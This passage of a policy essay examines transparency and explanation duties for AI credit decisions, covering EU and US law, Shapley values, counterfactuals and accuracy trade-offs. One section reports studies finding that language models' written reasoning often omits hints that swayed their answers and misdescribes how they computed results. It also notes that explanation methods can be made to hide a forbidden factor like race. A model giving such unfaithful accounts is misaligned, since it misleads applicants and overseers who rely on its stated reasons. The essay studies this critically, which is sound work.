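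New and Castro also point out that laws in areas such as housing and finance already forbid discrimination and disparate impact, whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. Such laws help only while governments enforce them, and the American federal government has changed course on employment. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026.

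The opinion isn't law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. According to Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have put such liability into state law. But the EEOC has decided to close investigations that rest on disparate impact alone. A ratio of 0.75 could now help a plaintiff in New York but lead to no action by the EEOC. This is a serious weakness in New and Castro's approach, because without process requirements the public depends almost entirely on somebody acting on the results.

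### The charge of a double standard

Another objection to process transparency is that nobody requires it of people. The Niskanen Center quotes the investor Vijay Pande, who says human intelligence has always been a black box. John Zerilli and colleagues made the argument more carefully in 2019. When a loan officer refuses an application, the applicant may expect reasons, but not a description of what went on in the officer's brain, which the officer couldn't give. Even the stated reasons may be a story made up afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues argued that machines should be explained in the same practical way, and that requiring an account of a model's inner workings holds it to a higher standard than people meet.

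This is a good argument against asking every bank to publish its model's weights, but it doesn't justify publishing only results. An applicant who is entitled to reasons when a loan officer makes the decision would, by the same standard, be entitled to them when the bank uses a model.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. Practical reasons may not be enough if an automated car has caused an accident and engineers have to find the design fault before it happens again. A faulty model can also affect more people than a loan officer with a strange prejudice, since it may score every applicant the bank has rather than only those who come to one officer's desk. And a model is in some ways easier to test than a person, because an officer who sees the same file again with one fact changed remembers the first version.

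The double standard is harder to defend for measured results. No law makes New York employers publish the bias of their human recruiters, as Wright and colleagues observe, so a candidate who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 can't know whether asking for a human would help. The Niskanen Center raises a similar question about driverless cars. Human drivers caused more than 37,000 deaths in the United States in 2016, and driverless cars might be worth allowing once they cause fewer, even if they still cause many. The bank's error rates would also be more useful if they appeared next to those of its loan officers.

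### Good averages and bad reasons

A system can have good results overall and still decide a particular case on improper grounds. Suppose the bank's model takes 5 points off applications that arrive on a Friday, because past Friday applicants repaid slightly less often. The error rates might improve a little, and the impact ratio would hardly change if both groups apply on Fridays equally often. But someone who would have scored 52 on Thursday gets 47 on Friday and loses the loan because of the day they applied. Published averages won't reveal this, so a reader would need to see the rule or an honest account of the individual decision.

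Martin and Waldman's experiments suggest that most people would object. They gave participants short invented scenarios and varied the importance of the decision, its outcome, the data the company had used and the safeguards it offered. Good outcomes made a decision seem more legitimate, and the chance to appeal helped when the outcome was bad. Neither made up for using race or the day of the week. These opinions don't prove that such decisions are wrong, but a bank that relies on good average results to win trust should expect to lose it once customers learn about the Friday rule.

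The figures may also be out of date, because borrowers can default years into a loan. By the time the bank has complete error rates for its five-year loans, it has probably retrained the model, so the rates describe a version it no longer uses. Early defaults give some warning of errors, but a model can predict defaults in the first few months well and later ones poorly.

Small groups may not appear in the figures. New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20 percent of ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The exception makes statistical sense, because if five of the bank's 300 applicants belonged to such a group, one more approval would raise the group's rate by 20 percentage points. But those five people can't learn from the published results whether the bank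 treats people like them fairly, so they have to look at the bank's decision rule or the reasons the bank gives them.

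## How a single decision is explained, and whether the explanation is true

An applicant who learns too little from published averages can ask the bank for its reasons. European and American law both give applicants some right to an explanation, but they differ on who can ask, what the bank has to tell the applicant, and how accurate the explanation has to be.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

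Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask whether an organisation has made an automated decision about them. If it has, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what the processing means for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the provisions and shows that the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which isn't binding, and not in the article itself. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that it does.

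The right covers decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the Court ruled, in a case about SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank whose loan officers nearly always follow the score must therefore give applicants an explanation, even if an officer signs every refusal. The bank may not have to if its officers really weigh each file.

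The revised Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants for consumer credit a wider right to an explanation. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Under Article 18(8), applicants can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, put their own view, and have a person review a refusal, as long as automated processing of personal data played some part in the credit assessment. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or loans above 100,000 euros, so someone borrowing to buy a house has to rely on other rules.

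The explanation should cover the "logic" of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, finds this vague, since it could mean anything from a notice that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. Courts have disagreed about similar wording in the GDPR. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights, which apply to all cases, whereas the adviser to the EU court in the SCHUFA case also wanted the reasons for the particular result. The difference matters little for the loan formula, because anyone who knows that a missed payment subtracts 10 points can work out the reasons for a particular result. It matters a great deal for a neural network, where income might carry half the weight across all applicants while missed payments decide one applicant's case.

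Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for affected people to get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies even if a person, such as a loan officer, made the final decision. But it doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. Article 86 could still help someone whose mortgage application a loan officer refused after looking at a score.

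It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, and the amendment of July 2026 didn't postpone it. But under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A bank can argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant can reply that lawmakers listed the parts they wanted to delay and didn't include Article 86. The bank's argument seems a little stronger, because only the postponed rules determine which systems are high-risk.

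The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on the article. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the law and complain to a regulator about it. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a proposal to amend the GDPR.

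### The American duty to give principal reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. A lender that refuses an application must state its "principal reasons" or tell the applicant how to get them. In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. It also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it could write "missed payments" without saying how many points the applicant lost for them.

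Congress required lenders to give applicants their reasons for denying credit. It expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short or find mistakes in their files. Both aims depend on the reasons being true. If false reasons were allowed, a lender that turned someone down because of their ethnicity could write "insufficient income".

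Lenders now have less official advice on how the duty to give reasons applies to AI. The CFPB had confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders using complex models must give accurate and specific reasons, like all other lenders. It withdrew both circulars in 2025. In April 2026 it also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The duty to give reasons survived both changes, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

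Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct it, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). An applicant whose record wrongly shows two missed payments may find this more useful than any list of reasons.

### Shapley values: dividing the score among the facts

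The CFPB's interpretation suggests ways to find the principal reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. The refused applicant has 5 points fewer than average for income, 2 fewer for debt and 15 fewer for missed payments, so missed payments come first.

This is easy because the formula is a sum. In a neural network a missed payment has no fixed value, and the bank needs a rule for dividing the score among facts that affect one another. The usual rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how the members of a group should share what they had earned together. Here the facts are the members, and the thing to share is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. The contribution of fact i is:

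φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

There are n facts, and the sum runs over every group S of |S| facts that doesn't include fact i. v(S) is the model's score for an imaginary person who has the applicant's values for the facts in S and the reference values for all the others.

The formula describes a simple procedure. Start with the average applicant, who scores 55, and switch the facts to the real applicant's values one at a time. Switching income brings the score to 50, switching debt to 48, and switching missed payments to 33. Then repeat this in every possible order and average the changes for each fact. Three facts have six orders, and because the loan formula is a sum, each fact causes the same change in all six:

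| Fact | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | −5 |
| Debt | −2 |
| Missed payments | −15 |
| Total | −22, from 55 to 33 |

The contributions always add up to the whole difference, which is much of the method's appeal. But calculating them takes a lot of computation for a larger model. SCHUFA's twelve criteria would give 4,096 combinations of switched and unswitched facts, and a model with 250 inputs would give more than 10^75. Software such as SHAP, which Amsterdam uses for its housing model, therefore estimates the contributions or takes shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

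The result depends on the reference. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who only just got a loan. Many different people score exactly 50, and two of them give opposite answers:

| Reference applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 44, debt 12, one missed payment | −7 | 0 | −10 |
| Income 60, debt 10, two missed payments | −15 | −2 | 0 |

Both rows add up to the missing 17 points. In the first row, the main reason for the refusal is missed payments. In the second, it is income, and missed payments don't count at all. A bank that was free to choose the reference could therefore influence which reason it gave the applicant.

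Shanklin and colleagues examined this problem in a procedure for writing refusal notices that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the company applied to patent. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a favourable reference at the 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues think a reference close to the approval line suits a notice better, because the applicant wants to know why they were refused, not why they fell short of an excellent customer. The table shows that this alone doesn't solve the problem. The CFPB's other example is more helpful because it uses the averages of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, which a bank can't pick to suit itself.

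Facts that affect a decision only in combination cause a different problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley's rule splits the 4 equally, giving each linked factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either linked factor would lower the risk by the full 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the bank had recorded the use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

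### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed another kind of explanation in 2018. A counterfactual describes a small change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. To find one, a computer solves:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's real facts are x and the altered facts are x′. The model gives the altered facts the score f(x′), and the applicant needed the score y′, here 50. The squared term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and the distance d is large when x′ is far from x. Raising the weight λ brings the altered score closer to the target, and minimising the distance keeps the change to the facts small.

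For the loan, some candidates are:

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 53 | Approved |
| No debt | 45 | Refused |
| Income of 64 | 50 | Approved |
| Income of 44 and one missed payment | 50 | Approved |

The smallest change that would reverse the decision depends on how the bank compares a missed payment with a thousand euros of income. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 euros and missed payments by 1, removing two missed payments is a change of 2 and raising income by 34,000 euros is a change of 3.4, so the bank tells the applicant about the missed payments. If incomes typically vary by 25,000 euros, the income change is only 1.36, so the bank tells the applicant about income instead.

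The Shapley values show why the applicant's score differs from the average, and missed payments are clearly the largest part of the difference. But an applicant with the average number of missed payments, 0.5, and otherwise the same facts would score 48 and still not get the loan. Someone who treats the largest contribution as advice could therefore do what it seems to suggest and be refused again. A counterfactual shows what would have been enough to get the loan, but not how much each fact counted or what else the model used.

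Some counterfactuals can reveal an error without giving the applicant anything to act on. "No missed payments" is useful to someone whose bank recorded them by mistake, but someone who really missed them can't now pay on time. Similarly, the older applicant in Górski's example can't become younger, but might be able to cancel some credit cards. A good letter would give at least one change that reveals possible errors and one that the applicant can act on. The EU court seems open to this kind of explanation, since it mentioned telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result.

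### Methods and tests that disagree

Methods with the same aim often disagree, which is more troubling than the difference between these two kinds of explanation. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods that rank the inputs to a decision by importance, including LIME, which imitates the model around a single case with a simpler one, and a method based on Shapley values. On several datasets, including COMPAS defendants and German credit applicants, the methods often disagreed about which facts mattered most in a case, their order, or the direction in which they pushed the decision. Most of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed had met this problem at work. Many had no principled way to resolve it, and some trusted the method they knew best.

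This gives a bank the freedom to choose its reasons, which worries critics of explanation. A bank could even disguise a forbidden reason, such as race, because researchers have shown that whoever controls a model can make common explanation methods list harmless factors when its decisions really depend on a forbidden one.

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the output. Some tests of faithfulness check dependence, by changing the fact that the explanation names and seeing whether the score changes. Others check sufficiency, by keeping that fact, making all the others average, and seeing whether the result stays the same. With two missed payments and otherwise average facts, an applicant would score 40 and still be refused, so a letter that gives missed payments as the reason passes the sufficiency test. A letter that gives income as the reason fails it, because an applicant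 with an income of 30 and otherwise average facts would score exactly 50 and get the loan.

But the tests also disagree. Suppose another bank takes off 20 points if someone has missed a payment or left a phone bill unpaid, and this applicant has done both. A letter naming the missed payment passes the sufficiency test, because one missed payment is enough for the deduction. It fails the dependence test, because the unpaid phone bill would still have led to the 20-point deduction without the missed payment. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

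They still consider faithfulness meaningful. In their view, all these tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, but "missed payments" by itself doesn't make a precise claim. It might mean that the missed payments were enough for a refusal, or that the applicant would have got the loan without them. Once someone decides which claim the letter makes, that claim is either true or false. This seems right, and it suggests that lawmakers who require "accurate" reasons still need to specify what a stated reason claims.

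### When a language model gives its own reasons

A bank might instead ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read the whole application and recommend a decision. Many current models write a "chain of thought", a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. This passage is more text from the same model, and it may leave out what mattered to the recommendation. It can still make a separate explanation method seem unnecessary, because it reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

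Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option and an answer key hidden in the file's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

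The models usually did not mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent, and both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful passages were on average longer than its faithful ones, so length was not a sign of honesty. Further training to answer correctly made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder set.

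A hint in an exam question is something like a first name in a loan application. If the name sways the recommendation but the written reasons mention only income and debt, the applicant gets a clear, well-argued letter that leaves out the one factor they would have objected to.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a test in which models answered pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a sensible-looking argument each time, can't have reached both answers by those arguments. GPT-4o mini did this in 13 percent of the pairs tested and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned first, in 0.04 percent. Reasoning models did better, but none was entirely faithful.

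Newer models mention hints more often, but the rate varies by model. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeats the hint experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 40 percent of cases for the worst model and about 90 percent for the best. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the reasoning separately from the answer that a user sees. In 55 percent of the cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, the hint came up in the reasoning but not in the answer. A bank that based its letters on the answers would lose this information even if the model had written it down.

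These percentages depend on how acknowledgements are detected. A related paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three detection methods on the same passages and got overall rates between about 70 and 83 percent. The methods also ranked the models differently. A bank that wanted to advertise its model as faithful could choose the method that gave it the highest rate.

### Looking inside the model

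Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations instead of its account of them. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled particular prompts. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was false, probably because the model had learned to explain sums from texts that people wrote.

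Siddharth Boppana and colleagues (2026) trained small programs, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal state while it was still reasoning. On easy questions, the probes could often predict the answer long before the written reasoning indicated it. The model had in effect already settled on its answer, and the rest of the reasoning contributed little. The reasoning was more genuine on hard questions.

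Work like this can show that a stated reason is false, which can't be learned from reading the reason alone. It isn't yet a good basis for a letter explaining a decision to an applicant. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of the calculation. An expert also has to decide what each part of the network represents, so the applicant would be relying on that expert's interpretation.

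A more realistic use is to check explanations. If the bank cites missed payments in its letter, an examiner could look for signs that the model had inferred the applicant's ethnicity and that this influenced its recommendation. Finding them would refute the letter, although finding nothing wouldn't prove it true. This check is less necessary for ordinary credit models, because a tester can change each input and see how the score changes. A language model reads free text, in which a name, an address or a turn of phrase might affect the recommendation, and nobody can list all the possible inputs in advance.

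### Plausible falsehoods

If explanations are often unfaithful, a legal duty to explain might do harm. A bank that has to give applicants a reason might buy software that writes one. The applicant cannot check the reason or tell the letter from one an honest bank would send. Someone who believes a false reason may be worse off than someone who gets no letter and knows that the reason is missing.

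Górski makes a version of this objection, calling technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a company can comply with the law on paper while the consumer learns nothing useful. He would instead require a justification, in which the bank sets out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, then argues from them to its decision, much as a court does. An applicant can dispute such an argument more easily than a table of weights.

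A justification would be easier to read, but it could still be false, and could even make falsehood more of a problem. A skilled writer can justify a refusal by citing income and debt even if the model rejected the applicant because of their postcode. The American rule guards against this by requiring the reasons given to be factors that were actually scored. The bank should therefore justify its decision on the grounds that produced it, and somebody has to check that it has done so.

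The law can require that check. Counterfactuals such as "without the missed payments you would have got the loan" are the easiest to test, because the regulator can run the model once more without the missed payments and see whether it approves the loan. A regulator could sample letters and count how often the promised change changes the decision. To test Shapley values, the regulator also has to know which reference the bank used, but the bank can state it. For a language model, the tester could change the name on an application and see whether the recommendation changes while the stated reasons stay the same. In every case the bank would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision.

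Approving an explanation method in advance isn't enough, because a method with suitable properties can still give the wrong reason in a particular case. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements, which could help a bank choose one. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the test together with the grounds for choosing it, so that outsiders can dispute the choice. Otherwise a bank could choose whichever test suits it, just as it could choose whichever reasons suit it.

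Testing a sample of letters will miss some false ones, and a bank that knows the test can adjust its explanations to pass without making them more faithful in general. But the objection assumes that nobody checks the explanations, and the law can require checks. A bank whose explanations kept failing would have to find a better method of explaining its decisions or use a model simple enough not to need one, even if that model were less accurate.

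## The objection from accuracy and cost

A model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation might make more mistakes than a complex one. The OECD lists this among the drawbacks of explainability, and Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* raises the same trade-off for governments that use algorithms.

People can follow a model only if it has fairly few variables and simple relations between them. If repayment depends on more than that, the model will misjudge some applicants. The loan formula takes off 10 points for every missed payment. Suppose missed payments are a strong sign of trouble in people with large debts and a weak one in everybody else. The formula then deducts too little for the first group and too much for the second, and changing the 10 to another number reduces one error but increases the other.

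Suppose a complex model decides 8 percent of cases wrongly and a readable one 9 percent. Over 10,000 loan decisions, the readable model would make 900 errors instead of 800, which is a serious drawback if the gap exists.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns structured data, or tables of meaningful facts such as income and debt. When such data is well prepared, Rudin argues, neural networks often do no better than simple methods like logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts much as the loan formula does and turns the total into a probability.

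One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, which uses more than 130 factors. A machine learning program called CORELS produced a model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the model and COMPAS had similar error rates. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison shows that a product can be more complicated than it needs to be, not that complex machine learning has nothing to add.

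Long lists of inputs also lead to more typing errors. If staff get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of files with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent of files with three entries. A test on clean data won't show this loss of accuracy.

Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, because people who can understand a model can use it to improve the data. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on the same data. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and fixing these improved performance significantly. Rudin gives no figure for the improvement and is an advocate describing their own project, but the mechanism is plausible.

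### The asthma pattern

The best-known case for readable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

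A less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent home some of the people who most needed that care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. They knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression.

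Measuring accuracy wouldn't have exposed the danger, since the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. A bank could make the same mistake. Suppose its officers used to approve people with several missed payments only after checking their savings, and most of those borrowers repaid. A model trained on these loans may learn that missed payments are harmless. It would predict the outcomes of the old loans accurately, but then approve new applicants whose savings nobody had checked.

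In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used an additive model, which gives each fact its own curve and adds up the results. The risk can rise slowly up to a certain age and steeply after it, which the loan formula's fixed points don't allow. The model also used ten pairs of facts in combination. Its AUC was 0.858, ahead of the best opaque model they tried (0.849) and logistic regression (0.843). It matched the best opaque model in a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

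The new model also learned the asthma pattern, but an expert could see the curve and delete it. How readable the model is depends on the reader, since a doctor could work through its 56 curves and charts in an afternoon but a patient probably couldn't.

### Which mistakes matter

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in 2022 on two problems from public policy. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, and the other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. They trained three opaque and four readable kinds of model on each problem. The best readable model's overall accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best opaque model's.

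But the school could tutor only a quarter of the students, and the tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so Bell and colleagues also measured how often the models were right about the quarter they ranked highest. For the students, opaque and readable models were both right 77 percent of the time. For the houses, the best opaque model was right 85 percent of the time and the best readable one 78 percent, so the readable model would waste 70 more visits in 1,000 inspections. A bank with money for only a quarter of its applicants should compare models on the quarter they rank highest, because overall accuracy could hide a difference there.

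Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand "readable" models better. For each problem, 168 people who worked in education or real estate tried to predict a model's output and name the fact that counted most. They did about equally well with both kinds of model, and found the readable ones more confusing. These results are a reason not to judge a model's readability by its type. However, the tasks didn't test whether people would notice something like the asthma pattern, and noticing such patterns is a better reason for wanting a readable model.

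### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons suggest that readable models are slightly less accurate than older opaque models and further behind the newest. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence against the trade-off, at least for modern additive models. But *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) found a gap. Across 13 datasets, four opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. If the models were ranking borrowers, then in 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad borrower, the opaque models would put an average of 83 pairs in the wrong order, the additive model 100 and the linear model 117.

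The performance gap between readable and opaque models varies widely by dataset, which an average does not show. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores between 0 and 1 on seven datasets. Logistic regression trailed the best opaque model by 0.015 on one dataset and by 0.616 on another. The best readable model was never more than 0.064 behind, but on most datasets that model was the paper's own new method.

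TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, covers a wider range of methods. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports TabArena results for 99 of them. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines the measure as how far the best method's error on each dataset is below the given method's error, averaged over the datasets.

| Kind of model | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|
| Best foundation models for tables | 3–4% |
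| Boosted trees, tuned | 17–18% |
| Additive model, tuned | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | 34% |

Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, have long been the usual opaque choice for data like a bank's, and the additive model comes close to them in accuracy. The foundation models are much more accurate. These neural networks learn from huge numbers of artificial tables, then make predictions for a new table from its past cases. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best method's error was only about 8 percent lower than that of one leading kind of boosted trees. By late 2026 the difference was 17 percent.

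The errors in this table aren't shares of wrong decisions. But if wrong decisions fell in the same proportion, a bank whose additive model got 900 loans wrong could reduce that to about 715 by using the best method for its data. Rudin's claim was easier to defend when boosted trees were the best-performing models.

Researchers are also making the new models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one that shows how much weight each past case had in a prediction. On 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable model without this feature. A bank could use it to tell an applicant which earlier borrowers influenced the prediction, but not why the model rated them as similar to the applicant.

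The evidence from credit scoring is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which combinations of models gained 3 to 5 AUC points. With that gain, a lender would correctly rank 30 to 50 more of every 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaults and one who repays. Yet logistic regression is still the standard in regulated retail lending. Lenders may find the lower accuracy acceptable, or they may expect trouble from regulators if they switch.

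A bank can use different kinds of models for different cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests a system for allocating donated kidneys that settles 93.5 percent of cases with readable rules. Its average decision cost was 9.1 percent higher than that of boosted trees, and about two-thirds of the increase came from the 14 percent of kidneys for which only one of its two readable methods supported the answer. A bank could similarly let the formula decide the clear cases and have its officers review those near the cutoff.

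### Images, language and general-purpose models

The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is much harder to deny for data that doesn't come in tables, such as images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. It is also harder to say what an interpretable model would be in that field, because a single pixel, unlike a missed payment, means nothing by itself.

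No one has written a set of rules that a person can follow and that answers questions, translates and writes programs as well as large language models do. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Complexity in Machine Learning* compares the two parameters of a simple linear model with the 175 billion of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A law that allowed only models a person can follow would in effect ban general-purpose AI.

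A bank that uses a language model for one part of a decision need not use it for the rest. The model could read an applicant's payslips and letters, extract the income, the debt and the missed payments, and leave the score to a formula. The applicant can check those three figures, even without being able to follow how the model read the documents.

### Requiring a simple model or an account of a complex one

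The accuracy objection is strongest against a law that makes a bank use a simple model. A duty to document a complex model doesn't make it less accurate, because the bank can write down where the past loans came from without changing the model. Most explanations of single decisions don't reduce accuracy either, since the bank can apply an explanation method to a finished model. Rudin notes that the GDPR requires an explanation but not an interpretable model.

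In practice the two duties can amount to the same thing. If the law requires faithful explanations and the bank can't produce them for its neural network, it has to switch to a simpler model, which may be less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer think banks and others can often avoid this. They rebuilt models' predictions from explanations alone and reached an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the additive model's, so they lean towards keeping the opaque model and explaining it. But their test measures how much explanations convey over many cases, so it doesn't establish that the reason in one applicant's letter is true.

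In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that a readable model may be less accurate. They would still rather face that loss openly than rely on explanations of opaque models, and they call such explanations "fool's gold".

Rudin suggests two rules that take the objection into account. One would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. This would not reduce accuracy, though someone has to decide how close counts as equal. The other would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. A bank that wants to keep its neural network could comply by making a half-hearted attempt at a readable model, so the regulator should be able to let somebody else try. The second rule still seems good, because it replaces a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for the specific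 problem.

### What documentation costs

Rudin says readable models need more computing and more knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. For tasks like approving or refusing a loan, no method was reliably best, so a bank would have to try several.

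Documenting a complex model also costs money. The best-known estimate comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while preparing the AI Act. The study estimated the staff time needed for the tasks that each of five requirements would create. For a system worth 170,000 euros, it put the cost at about 29,300 euros. That estimate is the source of the figure that DataGuidance and others reported, 17 percent of AI investment.

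Most of that sum has little to do with transparency. About 4,400 euros goes to documents and records and about 3,600 to information for users, together less than 5 percent of the system's value. The rest covers training data, human oversight, and making the system robust and accurate, much of which a careful bank would pay for anyway.

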